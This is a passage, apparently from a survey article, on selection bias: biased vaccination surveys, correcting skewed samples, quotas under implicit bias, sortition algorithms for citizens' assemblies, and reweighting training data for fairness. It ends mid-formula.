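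Surveys in other countries were also inaccurate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a weighted survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average, and one with 2,700 by 14 points. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official figures and found errors ranging from 10.7 points too low to 17.8 points too high. A small sample doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since two of the three other small or medium-sized American surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the benchmark.

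A biased survey can also mismeasure changes over time. Both large American surveys overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. This can happen even if everyone's willingness to respond stays constant. Early in 2021, eligibility rules largely determined who was vaccinated. Later, vaccination depended more on personal choice, which may be more closely related to willingness to answer surveys.

### When a selected sample is enough

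Under some conditions, an analyst can still use a skewed pool to work out how common an outcome is within a group across the whole population. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) sets out those conditions.

Without outside data, a sampler can correct a skewed pool only if entry into the pool is unrelated to the outcome among members of the same group. For example, women may enter less often than men, but women with the outcome must enter at the same rate as women without it. Quotas can correct this kind of skew, which is proportion skew without within-group skew.

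If the outcome does affect who enters the pool, different populations can produce identical data, just as different workforces could produce a pool with 10% women. For example, if three-quarters of the graduates who report their income are high earners, that may be the true share among all graduates. It may also be that only half of all graduates are high earners, but they report three times as often as the rest. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that no method can distinguish such cases without further assumptions.

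If entry to the pool depends only on the outcome, the pool still gives the correct odds ratio between groups. For example, suppose the outcome is a trait that 40% of women and 20% of men have, and that anyone with it is three times as likely to enter. In the pool, 67% of women and 43% of men have the trait. Both percentages are too high, but the odds of having the trait are 2.7 times as high for women as for men, the same as in the population.

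Outside data can rescue more cases. Suppose an analyst wants to know what share of women chief executives wear a suit in their official portrait. The true figures are 80% at large companies and 30% at small ones. The pool has too many women from large companies, so a simple count gives

0.67 × 80% + 0.33 × 30% = 63%.

If a business register shows that only 40% of the women run large companies, the analyst can combine that figure with the percentages from the pool:

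0.40 × 80% + 0.60 × 30% = 50%.

The general formula, where *x* is the group, *y* the outcome and *c* the additional attribute, is

*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>c</sub> *P*<sub>pool</sub>(*y* | *x*, *c*) · *P*<sub>pop</sub>(*c* | *x*).

A sampler can apply the same correction by adding quotas within the group. To select 20 women, it would choose 8 from large companies and 12 from small ones.

To use the formula, the pool must record company size alongside gender and dress, and the outside source must give company size separately for women and men. Each combination of gender and company size also needs some members in the pool, or there is nothing to average. The hardest condition is that, among women at companies of the same size, entry into the pool must be unrelated to dress. If editors prefer portraits with suits, the answer will still be wrong. Analysts can rarely detect selection bias from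 the data alone, so they have to justify this condition from knowledge of how the pool was formed.

The Census survey was weighted in the same way, but by age, sex, race and education instead of company size, and good outside figures were available for all four. If most respondents reported their vaccinations correctly, the condition that failed was that respondents be typical of the people in their category.

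The most direct remedy is to use an outside figure for the outcome itself. From June 2021, the AP-NORC survey weighted its COVID-19 responses to the CDC's vaccination count, which by design removed the error in its estimate of vaccination. The weighting can also improve estimates for related questions, such as views on the vaccine, but is not guaranteed to improve unrelated ones. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) extends the use of unbiased outside data to estimating a treatment's effect, which requires further assumptions about what else influences the outcome. When people choose whether to join the pool, organisers can instead try to estimate each person's probability of joining.

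### Measuring whether a model is fair

Developers often measure a model's accuracy separately for each group, a practice called disaggregated evaluation. A test set with equal numbers from each group makes the results equally precise, but the people sampled from a group may still not be typical of it. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that comparing groups' results can mislead even when the data are representative, and that a skewed sample makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

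Suppose 10% of patients with mild symptoms and 50% of patients with severe symptoms have a disease, and a model knows only the symptoms. At best, it is right for 90% of patients with mild symptoms and 50% of those with severe symptoms. If 80% of women but only 50% of men have mild symptoms, the model is right for 82% of women and 70% of men, although it treats women and men with the same symptoms identically. The 12-point gap arises because men more often have severe symptoms, for which the disease is harder to predict. It does not show that the model could be more accurate for men.

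Within-group skew can hide such a gap. If men with mild symptoms are more willing to join the study and make up 80% of the men in the test set, the model scores 82% for both groups. Weighting the men's results to match the true mix of symptoms would reveal the 70%. Pfohl and colleagues recommend weighted comparisons alongside the ordinary ones, and an explicit account of how people entered the data.

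Errors are harder to find when having the disease affects whether a patient enters the data. Suppose women with the disease are four times as likely to enter as women without it, but men enter at the same rate either way. Among patients whose true risk is 20%, 50% of the women and 20% of the men in the data will have the disease. A model trained on these data will predict a 50% risk for these women, and the prediction will look accurate when tested on data from the same source. Balancing the numbers of women and men in the test set does not change either percentage.

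If the fourfold difference applied to men too, the model would give both groups 50%. Its scores would then mean the same thing for women and men, but would be too high for both. Pfohl and colleagues derive the general pattern for the best possible model that uses group membership. Such a model remains correct in the population if entry depends only on the features it uses, or only on the group. If entry depends only on the outcome, equal scores still imply equal risks across groups, but the scores don't match those risks. If entry depends on the outcome together with the group or the features, equal scores may not imply equal risks.

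### Biased scores with the right order

Quotas can correct one kind of distortion within a pool without any outside data. Suppose 50 women and 50 men apply for 20 places. True ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, but the reviewers halve every woman's score. About 25 men score above 0.5 and no woman does, so all 20 places go to men, whose average ability is 0.8. With a quota of ten women and ten men, the reviewers pick the best ten of each, and the average ability rises to 0.9.

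The quota works because halving every woman's score leaves the women in the right order, so the reviewers can still tell which women are strongest even though they cannot compare women with men. Once the quota has settled how many people to select from each group, the biased scores are good enough for choosing within each group.

*Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models the Rooney Rule, which the National Football League adopted in 2002 to require teams to interview at least one minority candidate for a head coach's job. In the model, a committee underrates every minority candidate by the same factor, and true ability follows a power law, so a few people are far better than the rest.

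They found that the rule improves the expected quality of the finalists only if the bias is large enough. Suppose a committee is choosing two finalists from equal numbers of minority and majority applicants, and only a quarter as many people reach a given level of ability each time that level doubles. Their formula then implies that the rule helps if the committee underrates minority candidates by a factor of more than about 1.85. If there are half as many minority as majority applicants, the factor has to exceed about 2.9. Below these thresholds, the rule more often replaces a stronger candidate with a weaker one, or lowers quality by more when it does.

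The thresholds are high partly because there are only two places. Even if the groups are equally able, the two best applicants will often both come from the majority. With more places, each group's share of the best applicants tends to be close to its share of all applicants. *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) proves that if abilities are evenly spread, as in the example above, a quota equal to the group's share of the applicants recovers nearly all the lost quality when there are many places. The organiser can set this quota without knowing how strong the bias is.

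Here the right target for a group is its share of the pool. If the women and men who apply are equally able, and women are a quarter of the applicants, they should make up about a quarter of the best applicants, whatever their share of the population.

Celis and colleagues tested the idea with scores from the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, taken by about 385,000 students. They treated the scores as true ability and simulated an employer who cuts women's scores to a half or a quarter of their value, then ranks 100 out of 1,000 candidates. With a suitable quota, the selection came close to the best possible. A wide range of quotas, up to the women's share of the candidates, improved the selection, so an employer would not need to find the exact best quota.

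### When the order is wrong too

The argument fails if the bias differs between members of the same group. Suppose the reviewers halve the scores of the 25 women who have taken a career break and score the other 25 correctly. A quota of ten women then selects the top ten without a break. Their average ability is 0.8 instead of 0.9, and no woman with a career break gets a place. The quota corrects the number of women but not the bias against those who took a break, much as the executive quota did with large and small companies.

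Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022), in *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, study this problem when people belong to two groups and suffer both penalties. If 400 people apply for 200 places, with 100 each of white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and every group has the same even spread of ability, a fair selection takes the best 50 from each. But the penalties could be so severe that the reviewers see almost no merit in anyone but the white men.

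The reviewers can meet separate quotas of 100 women and 100 Black applicants, which look proportional, by taking all 100 Black women. They then give the other 100 places to all the white men, so almost no white women or Black men get in. The total ability of this selection is only about two-thirds that of the fair one. Lowering both quotas to about 67 works better, because the reviewers then take all the white men and about 33 applicants from each of the other combinations of race and gender. This reaches 8/9 of the best total, and Mehrotra and colleagues prove that no pair of separate quotas can do better in this extreme case.

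A quota of about 50 for each combination recovers nearly everything, and again the organiser does not have to know the size of the penalties. But such quotas help only with biases that follow the chosen categories, so quotas on race and gender would not correct the penalty for career breaks.

Scores can also be noisier for one group than for another, for instance because reviewers know less about the schools its members attended. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) treats this as a separate source of discrimination. The highest scorers in the noisier group include more people whose scores were too high by chance, so their ranking is unreliable. A quota can limit how much the noise distorts the balance between groups, but it cannot identify the people whose scores were too low.

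A quota equal to a group's share of the applicants can also be too high when true ability has a different spread in each group. In a further test on the Indian exam, Celis and colleagues assumed that the exam understated women's ability and raised their scores until the averages for women and men were equal. For about 10,000 places, quotas between 11% and 19.4% women raised the average ability of those admitted. A 15% quota raised it most, although women were about a quarter of the candidates. This is probably because men's scores were more spread out, so men still had more of the very highest scores after the adjustment. The scores alone cannot show whether that spread reflects ability or unequal schooling.

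Finally, a correct ranking covers only the people who applied. In the example with 20 places, suppose the ten strongest women don't apply because they expect unfair treatment. A quota of ten then selects women with an average ability of 0.7, the same as the average of the ten men they replace. The quota still changes who gets in, but it no longer improves quality.

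## Selecting a panel from unrepresentative volunteers

A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary people, usually between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, to study a policy question and recommend what to do. Two assemblies in Ireland led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. Organisers choose the members partly by lot, a practice called sortition that dates back to ancient Athens, but they can choose only from people who are willing to come.

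The organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen people, and those who accept form the pool. An algorithm then draws the panel, which corresponds to the summary, from this pool. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) report in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* that only 2% to 5% of people typically accept. Some groups accept more often than others, so organisers set quotas close to the population's shares for attributes such as gender, age and education. Because the invitations are random, nearly all the skew comes from who chooses to accept, which makes this pool much easier to analyse than a collection of web images.

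### Quotas against equal chances

If everyone accepted, a plain lottery for *k* seats would give each of the *n* people in the population the same chance of selection, *k*/*n*. On average, the panel would match the population on every attribute, whether or not anyone had recorded it. When some people are more likely to accept than others, giving every volunteer an equal chance no longer ensures a panel that is representative on average.

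Suppose a city's organisers invite 40,000 residents to join a 40-seat assembly on climate change. Half the city's residents have degrees, half worry about climate change, and the two attributes are unrelated, so each of the four combinations describes a quarter of residents. Worried graduates accept 4% of the time, unworried people without degrees 1%, and everyone else 2%. This gives a pool of 900 volunteers. A lottery among them would fill about 27 seats with graduates and about 27 with worried people, instead of the 20 each that would match the city. To meet quotas of 20, the organisers have to give some volunteers better chances than others. The same is true whenever a group's share of the pool differs from the share its quota allows.

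Researchers have proposed two ways to distribute the chances of selection. Leximin makes them as equal as possible among the volunteers, within the quotas. The other method, 1/*q* selection, makes them equal across the whole population by favouring volunteers from groups that rarely accept. The table gives each group's expected seats and, in brackets, the chance that each of its volunteers is selected.

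| Group | Volunteers | Plain lottery | Leximin | 1/*q* selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, degree | 400 | 17.8 (4.4%) | 13.3 (3.3%) | 10 (2.5%) |
| Worried, no degree | 200 | 8.9 (4.4%) | 6.7 (3.3%) | 10 (5%) |
| Unworried, degree | 200 | 8.9 (4.4%) | 6.7 (3.3%) | 10 (5%) |
| Unworried, no degree | 100 | 4.4 (4.4%) | 13.3 (13.3%) | 10 (10%) |

Both methods select 20 graduates and 20 worried people. But leximin gives each of the two mixed groups only a sixth of the seats, although each is a quarter of the city. The quotas don't prevent this because they don't cover combinations of traits.

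Some pools force much larger gaps. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) gives an example that fits the same two quotas. Suppose the pool has 99 worried graduates, 50 people in each mixed group and one unworried person without a degree. A panel with 20 graduates and 20 worried people must contain equal numbers of worried graduates and unworried non-graduates. It can therefore include at most one worried graduate, and only if the unworried non-graduate also serves. Even if that person is certain of a seat, each worried graduate has a chance of about 1%, compared with 20% in a plain lottery. Lowering that person's chance would lower the worried graduates' chances in proportion.

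### Leximin

Older selection algorithms added people to the panel one at a time and tried to avoid breaking a quota later. They usually found a valid panel but did not control each volunteer's chance of selection. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) instead compute a lottery over whole panels that each meet every quota, and draw one panel at random. Leximin picks the lottery that makes the lowest individual chance as high as possible. Among lotteries that tie, it maximizes the second-lowest chance, and so on.

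A real pool allows far too many panels to list. The algorithm therefore starts with a few valid panels and finds the fairest lottery over them. It then searches for another valid panel that would make the lottery fairer, adds it, and repeats until no such panel exists. On ordinary computers this took between one second and 67 minutes for pools from ten real assemblies in Europe and North America. Five of them show the range of results:

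| Volunteers | Seats | Chance in a plain lottery | Lowest chance, older algorithm | Lowest chance, leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| 161 | 44 | 27.3% | at most 0.15% | 8.6% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

In nine of the ten pools, the older algorithm gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. Under leximin, the lowest chance any volunteer had was 26% to 65% of what a plain lottery would give. In the median pool, 46% of the volunteers had a smaller chance under the older algorithm than anyone had under leximin.

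The people the older algorithm passed over mostly had several attributes that were overrepresented in the pool. Flanigan and colleagues argue that their lower chance of selection is far too low to be justified as offsetting a higher rate of volunteering. In the median pool, the least favoured volunteers had less than a hundredth of the average chance. To make up for that, they would have to accept invitations a hundred times as often as the average person, which is impossible when the average acceptance rate is 2% to 5%.

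Leximin also suits a public draw. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned leximin's lottery into a numbered list of 1,000 panels and drew three digits live to choose one. A volunteer who appeared on 47 of the panels could see that their chance of selection was 4.7%. The Sortition Foundation, a British non-profit, had used leximin for more than 40 panels by June 2021.

### Selection in proportion to 1/*q*

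The 2020 method aims at equal chances for everyone in the population, counted from before the invitations go out. Let *q*<sub>i</sub> be person *i*'s participation probability, the chance that this person joins the pool when invited. From a pool *P*, the method selects each volunteer with probability

π<sub>i</sub> = *k* · (1/*q*<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j∈P</sub> (1/*q*<sub>j</sub>).

An invited person with a *q* of 1% has one chance in a hundred of adding 100 to the sum in the denominator. Each invited person therefore adds 1 on average, and the sum comes to about *r*, the number of people invited. Multiplying the chances of being invited, accepting and winning a seat gives

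(*r*/*n*) × *q*<sub>i</sub> × *k*/(*q*<sub>i</sub>*r*) = *k*/*n*,

which no longer depends on *q*<sub>i</sub>. In the example, a worried graduate has a 4% chance of an invitation, a 4% chance of accepting it and a 2.5% chance of then getting a seat. For an unworried person without a degree, the figures are 4%, 1% and 10%. Both products are 40 in a million.

The result holds only if the pool turns out roughly as expected. Flanigan and colleagues call a pool good if it meets three conditions:

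1. The formula gives nobody a chance above 100%.
2. Each group with a quota has an expected number of seats close to its share of the population.
3. The sum of the 1/*q* values is not much larger than *r*. Otherwise everyone's chance would be too small.

Whether pools are usually good depends on the ratio α = *q*\**r*/*k*, where *q*\* is the lowest participation probability in the population. The formula gives the least willing kind of volunteer a chance of about 1/α, so α has to be above 1. The proof assumes that each group with a quota is large enough for a proportional share of at least one seat. As α grows, nearly every pool is good, and the lower bound on each person's overall chance approaches *k*/*n*. Organisers can raise α by sending more invitations.

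The method then selects a panel by rounding the volunteers' chances together, because separate coin flips could give a panel of the wrong size. It shifts small amounts of probability between volunteers, keeping the total for the panel and for each group constant, until someone's chance reaches 0 (out) or 1 (in). It fixes that person's place and continues with the rest. A group's total can change only once the number of its undecided members is no larger than the number of attributes. The final count for any group can therefore differ from its expected value by at most the number of attributes, such as six seats for six attributes. A randomised version preserves each volunteer's chance exactly. Leximin, by contrast, never breaks a quota.

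### Estimating participation probabilities

Nobody observes *q* directly, and it cannot be inferred from the pool alone, just as a pool with 10% women could come from several different workforces. In the example, two-thirds of the volunteers have degrees because graduates accept twice as often, but the share would be the same if two-thirds of residents had degrees and everyone accepted equally often.

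A survey of the general population separates the two cases. For people of type *x*,

*q*(*x*) = (overall acceptance rate) × (share of *x* in the pool) / (share of *x* in the population).

In the example, 900 of 40,000 people (2.25%) accept. Worried graduates are 44.4% of the pool and 25% of the city, so their *q* is 2.25% × 44.4/25, or 4%. The survey doesn't need a question about whether people would join an assembly.

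With many attributes, most types are too rare to count in this way. Flanigan and colleagues therefore assume that each attribute affects willingness separately:

*q* = β<sub>0</sub> × β<sub>age</sub> × β<sub>education</sub> × …

Each β is the probability that nothing connected with its attribute stops the person from taking part, and β<sub>0</sub> covers reasons unrelated to any attribute. A computer then searches for the values that best explain the difference between the pool and the survey.

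### Climate Assembly UK

Flanigan and colleagues tried the method on the pool of Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020 to discuss how the country could reach net zero emissions. The Sortition Foundation had written to 30,000 randomly chosen households, reaching an estimated 60,000 eligible people. The researchers compared the volunteers with 1,915 people from the 2016 European Social Survey. After they removed 12 volunteers whose gender category did not exist in the survey, the pool had 1,715 people for 110 seats. The six attributes allow 1,152 combinations, so counting the people with each combination would not have worked.

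Education had the strongest estimated effect on willingness. Highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people accepted more often. The lowest participation probability in the pool was 0.78%, compared with an average of 2.9%. That makes α about 4.25, so the volunteers' chances of a seat ranged from about 2% to 24%.

For each of the 25 categories, such as "aged 16–29" or "Wales", the expected number of seats was within one of the proportional number. Individual panels varied more, but no category was more than five seats away from its proportional number in any panel, and 18 of the 25 stayed within three. Organisers often use tighter quotas, which allow only the whole numbers just above and below the exact share.

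To check each person's chance of selection, the researchers copied the survey respondents until they had 60 million artificial people, then drew 100,000 pools from them. Under 1/*q* selection, everyone's chance was very close to *k*/*n*. Under the Sortition Foundation's older greedy algorithm, chances ranged from below 0.5 to 1.3 times *k*/*n*. The greedy algorithm gave too low a chance to people who belonged to several reluctant groups at once, and to people in several eager groups. 1/*q* selection kept chances nearly equal with as few as 15,000 people invited, which is about where α falls to 1.

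The simulation treated the estimated participation probabilities as the true ones, so it tested the selection but not the estimates. In a separate, encouraging check, the model predicted a pool with almost the same make-up as the real one, including for pairs of attributes. But the researchers had fitted the model to that pool, and the check could cover only attributes recorded in both the pool and the survey. If the model overestimates a group's willingness to participate, that group's members get too small a chance of being selected.

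### Which people should have equal chances

The case for leximin is based on the volunteers, each of whom has offered to serve and can see how the draw treats them. Leximin also needs no estimate of people's willingness to serve. This is a practical advantage, because few members of the public could check a statistical model of who accepts invitations. Flanigan and colleagues, most of whom had also worked on the 2020 method, wrote a year later that the assumptions of the 2020 method were incompatible with current practice.

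The argument for 1/*q* selection is based on fairness to everyone the panel represents. On average, this method gives every combination of the recorded attributes proportional representation, including combinations that have no quota, as the table for the invented city shows. An eager volunteer may still resent having a smaller chance of selection because of their age or education.

Whether everyone has about the same overall chance of selection depends on what *q* means. They do if each person's willingness varies from day to day. But perhaps each person would either always accept or never accept, and *q* is the share of similar people who would. In the example, a willing worried graduate then has an overall chance of 0.1%, and a willing unworried person without a degree has 0.4%. Willing people's chances therefore differ, even though the average chance is the same in each group. Flanigan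 and colleagues point out that every willing person still has at least about *k*/*n*, which here is 0.004%, the chance they would have had if the whole population were willing. Other people's refusals don't lower a willing person's chance, but they raise some people's chances much more than others'.

Neither method can correct for the absence of people who would never accept. The formula requires *q* to be above zero, and the seats of those who always refuse go to willing people with the same recorded attributes. Weighting failed to remove this same within-group skew from the vaccination surveys. A panel may have the right number of people without degrees but include only those with free time and an interest in politics.

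### Choosing the attributes

Climate Assembly UK also had quotas for concern about climate change, which the main test left out. Only four people who were "not at all concerned" volunteered, too few to fill that group's share of the seats. In simulations with the same number of invitations, 754 of 1,000 pools had fewer than the six such volunteers that the quota required, so the shortage was not just bad luck. When the researchers raised the number of people reached to 600,000 in another simulation, 1/*q* selection could give everyone nearly equal chances with the concern quotas included.

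Leaving such an attribute out is risky, because quotas on demographics and party do little to balance climate concern. People also seem to care about this attribute. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026), 1,151 people in the UK repeatedly chose which of two invented assembly members would represent them better. The profiles listed seven characteristics, such as age, ethnicity and region, plus either a political party or a level of climate concern. A further 576 people saw profiles with both.

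For a general assembly, sharing a party mattered most by a wide margin. For a climate assembly, climate concern mattered most when the profiles left out party, and came second to party when they included both. Demographic characteristics had smaller but not negligible effects. For example, when choosing a member for a general assembly, respondents aged 16 to 29 were 21 percentage points less likely to choose someone from a different age group. Party alone correctly predicted 63% of the choices for a general assembly, while a weighted combination of all characteristics predicted 73%.

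These results support adding quotas for opinions, but they don't support dropping the demographic ones, because respondents judged individual members, whereas quotas are meant to balance the whole panel. One respondent drew this distinction, saying that ethnicity, gender and disability mattered only for ensuring that those groups were present. When asked what else would help, respondents most often named qualities that no quota covers, such as listening and openness. Each added quota also restricts the possible panels, which can make the volunteers' chances of selection more unequal.

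### False answers

Opinions are also hard to verify, and a volunteer who knows which groups are scarce can gain by lying. In the pool with 99 worried graduates, leximin always selects the single unworried person without a degree. If one of the 99 claims to be unworried and to have no degree, that volunteer's chance rises from 1% to 100%. In the pool of 900, the same lie raises a worried graduate's chance from 3.3% to 13.2%. The lie would work about as well under 1/*q* selection, which favours the same scarce group.

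Leximin is vulnerable because it raises the lowest chances without limiting the highest. An alternative called minimax keeps the highest chance as low as possible, which does most to limit the gain from lying. But in eight of the nine real pools that Baharav and Flanigan examined, it left some volunteers with practically no chance at all. Their own method, Goldilocks, minimises

(highest chance) / (average chance) + (average chance) / (lowest chance).

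In the pool of 900, this gives worried graduates a 2.2% chance of selection, the two mixed groups 5.6%, and unworried people without degrees 8.9%. Lying then raises a volunteer's chance by less than seven percentage points, compared with about ten under leximin.

In seven of the nine real pools, Goldilocks brought both the lowest and the highest chance of selection within 10% of the best possible. Leximin's highest chance was up to 3.5 times as large as necessary. In four of the pools, though, the quotas guaranteed at least one volunteer a seat whatever the algorithm. Inviting more people helps if it enlarges the scarce groups. When Baharav and Flanigan duplicated every volunteer in a pool where people could gain a lot by lying, that gain fell under Goldilocks but not under a close relative of leximin.

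Organisers have told the researchers that volunteers who lie mostly act alone and claim to belong to marginalised groups. The guarantees for Goldilocks also cover coordinated groups of liars who know the whole pool, so the danger in practice is probably smaller than in that worst case.

### Dropouts

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some panel members never turn up. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) compares dropout rates across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and the least educated dropped out more often. Young and less educated people were also less likely to volunteer for Climate Assembly UK, so dropouts can bring back some of the skew that the quotas removed.

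Organisers often keep alternates ready, but have to choose them before they know who will drop out. Assos and colleagues estimate each panel member's probability of dropping out from past assemblies, simulate 300 possible sets of dropouts, and search for the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. When they assumed these estimates were correct, a set of alternates half the size of the panel restored the quotas as well as choosing replacements from the whole pool after the dropouts.

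The results for the actual dropouts in three US assemblies were less clear. A version that assumed everyone was equally likely to drop out did best in two assemblies, one of which had only one dropout. The estimated probabilities were accurate only in the third. Both versions generally did better than scaling down the panel's quotas, so organisers could benefit from the method even without good data on dropouts.

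However, the method picks the best set of alternates without a lottery. This gives the alternates a second chance to join the panel that other volunteers lack, which can undo efforts to equalise chances. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, instead choose a panel that should stay close to its quotas after dropouts, and let the organisers set a minimum and a maximum for every volunteer's chance of selection. Their method also allows for errors in the estimated dropout probabilities and for members who drop out together, for instance in bad weather. In tests on real pools, narrowing the permitted range of chances made the remaining panel less representative, roughly in proportion. Greatly overestimating the errors in the dropout probabilities usually did more harm than underestimating them.

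## Training a model on a rebalanced subset

Many teams select a subset to train a model rather than to show to viewers. In 2018 Celis and colleagues measured the balance and diversity of their sampler's selections but trained no models on them. They ended by asking how a corrected sampler would affect a trained model's accuracy and bias. Later work suggests that balancing often helps a little, but that a model can still learn stereotypes from data with equal numbers of women and men.

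### Dropping items or weighting them

Suppose a pool has 900 items from a majority group and 100 from a minority group, and the model should serve both groups equally. A balanced subset keeps all 100 minority items and 100 of the majority items, and discards the other 800. The alternative is to keep all 1,000 items and give each one an importance weight, which sets how much the model's errors on it count during training. Each minority item gets a weight of 0.5/100 and each majority item 0.5/900, so each group's weights add up to one half.

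The effective sample size shows how much information each method keeps. When the weights add up to 1, it is 1 divided by the sum of their squares:

1 / (100 × (0.5/100)<sup>2</sup> + 900 × (0.5/900)<sup>2</sup>) = 1 / (0.0025 + 0.00028) = 360.

The balanced subset has 200 items with equal weights, so its effective sample size is 200. Weighting therefore keeps 1.8 times as much information, provided that outcomes vary about equally within the two groups. Both effective sample sizes are far below 1,000 because minority items are scarce. Even with a million majority items, weighting to equal shares could not raise the effective sample size above 400. A milder target loses less information. For a 27% minority share, weighting gives an effective sample size of about 757, and the largest possible subset has 370 items.

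*CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) drops items despite this arithmetic, citing earlier findings that dropping items tends to work better than weighting them. A very large model can fit every training example perfectly, which leaves no errors for the weights to act on. Weights matter more when a model sees billions of examples only a few times each, because it cannot fit them all. Very uneven weights can also make training erratic, since a few items dominate some of the updates.

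Selecting for variety has mixed effects on accuracy. Schuller and Ganacim (2026), in *Dataset Pruning from First Principles*, compared several ways to shrink a training set, including one that spreads its selection as widely as possible. On handwritten digits, that method reached 69% accuracy with 0.5% of the data, compared with 86% for a uniform random subset, perhaps because such a small subset has no room for unusual items. With 5% of the data, it did slightly better than random selection (99.0% against 98.2%). The method is not a P-DPP, so this is only indirect evidence about fairness-aware samplers.

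Schuller and Ganacim describe their method as unbiased, which means that, averaged over repeated draws, the subset's mean for any quantity equals the full dataset's. The method therefore keeps any skew in the pool's group shares, as a uniform random draw would. They report no accuracy figures by group.

### A weight between the pool and the target

Giving each group exactly its target weight is not always best. In *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) work out how much to reweight the groups. They assume that the pool has proportion skew but no within-group skew, and that the analyst knows everyone's group and the target shares. Their proofs also require a well-behaved training problem, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, so they do not cover deep networks.

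Let λ be the total weight of the minority in training, π its target share, and *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>0</sub> the numbers of minority and majority items. Compared with the best possible model, the trained model's expected extra error in the target population is at most

*C*<sub>bias</sub>(λ − π)<sup>2</sup> + *C*<sub>var</sub>(λ<sup>2</sup>/*n*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − λ)<sup>2</sup>/*n*<sub>0</sub>).

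The first term is the error from training for the wrong mix of groups. It is large when the two groups need very different predictions. The second term is random error due to limited data, and the expression in its brackets is 1 divided by the effective sample size. That expression is smallest when every item has the same weight, which happens when λ equals the minority's share of the pool, *s*.

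Completing the square turns the expression into (1/*n*<sub>0</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>1</sub>)(λ − *s*)<sup>2</sup> plus a constant. The whole bound is then the sum of two parabolas in λ, one lowest at the target share and the other at the pool's share. Its minimum lies between them:

λ\* = (1 − γ)π + γ*s*, where γ = *b*/(*a* + *b*), *a* = *C*<sub>bias</sub> and *b* = *C*<sub>var</sub>(1/*n*<sub>0</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>1</sub>).

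Statisticians call this kind of compromise shrinkage. The best weight moves closer to the pool's share when the minority has few items or when the groups are similar. If the same model is best for both groups, unweighted training is the right choice. As the dataset grows, γ approaches zero and the best weight approaches the target. In practice nobody knows the constants, so Asiaee and Aryan suggest trying several values of γ and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out data, weighted to the target shares.

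A test of the theory used 2,000 simulated people, 10% of them from a minority, with a target minority share of 50%. Each group had its own rule linking 50 features to the outcome. The error was lowest at a weight of about 0.30, where the effective sample size is about 1,385, compared with 720 at full weighting and 2,000 without weights. If the formula is exact here, ten times as much data would raise the best weight to about 0.46.

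The gain was small. Log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily, averaged 0.542 at the intermediate weight, 0.551 without weights and 0.556 with full weighting. Across 20 runs, each method's results had a standard deviation of 0.036 to 0.048, several times the gaps between the averages. The intermediate weight had the lowest average loss, as expected from the theory, but the test gives little reason to expect a noticeable improvement.

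The results on real data are similar. From the Adult census records, Asiaee and Aryan built training sets with 10%, 20% or 30% women and tested the models on data with 50% women. With 10% women in training, accuracy at predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 was 82.8% without weights, 83.0% with full weighting and 83.1% with shrinkage. Most of the differences on Adult are within one standard deviation, roughly half a percentage point. On COMPAS, records of US defendants that researchers use to predict reoffending, shrinkage raised accuracy from 65.2% to 66.8%, though full weighting already reached 66.5%.

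Shrinkage is more useful as protection against extreme weights. In one test, the training set had 500 records from the Adult dataset, and five of them (1%) were women. Making those five count for half of the training leaves an effective sample size of about 20. Full weighting lowered average accuracy from 82.1% to 81.3% and raised the standard deviation from 0.6 to 2.2 points. With shrinkage, average accuracy was 82.3%, about the same as without weights.

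### Fairness constraints that seem to raise accuracy

A fairness constraint is a condition the trained model has to meet. Demographic parity, for example, requires it to predict the favourable outcome for the same share of each group. Constraints normally reduce accuracy, because they rule out models that would otherwise be the best choice. But when the training data has the wrong group shares, a constraint can seem to improve accuracy.

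Suppose the pool is 90% men, the target population is half women, and the training procedure selects one of three models. Only model B meets the constraint.

| Model | Correct for men | Correct for women | Accuracy in the pool | Accuracy in the target population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 87% | 75% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| C | 78% | 86% | 79% | 82% |

Ordinary training picks A, because it does best in the pool. With the constraint, training has to pick B, which raises accuracy in the target population from 75% to 80%. Weighting the data to equal shares would lead to C, with 82%. The constraint therefore improves on ordinary training but gives accuracy two points lower than reweighting would.

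Asiaee and Aryan express this as a condition. Suppose the constraint has the same effect on the model as training with a minority weight of λ<sub>f</sub>, and let Δ be its true cost in accuracy. Leaving random error aside, the constraint will seem to help when

*C*<sub>bias</sub>(λ<sub>f</sub> − π)<sup>2</sup> + Δ < *C*<sub>bias</sub>(*s* − π)<sup>2</sup>,

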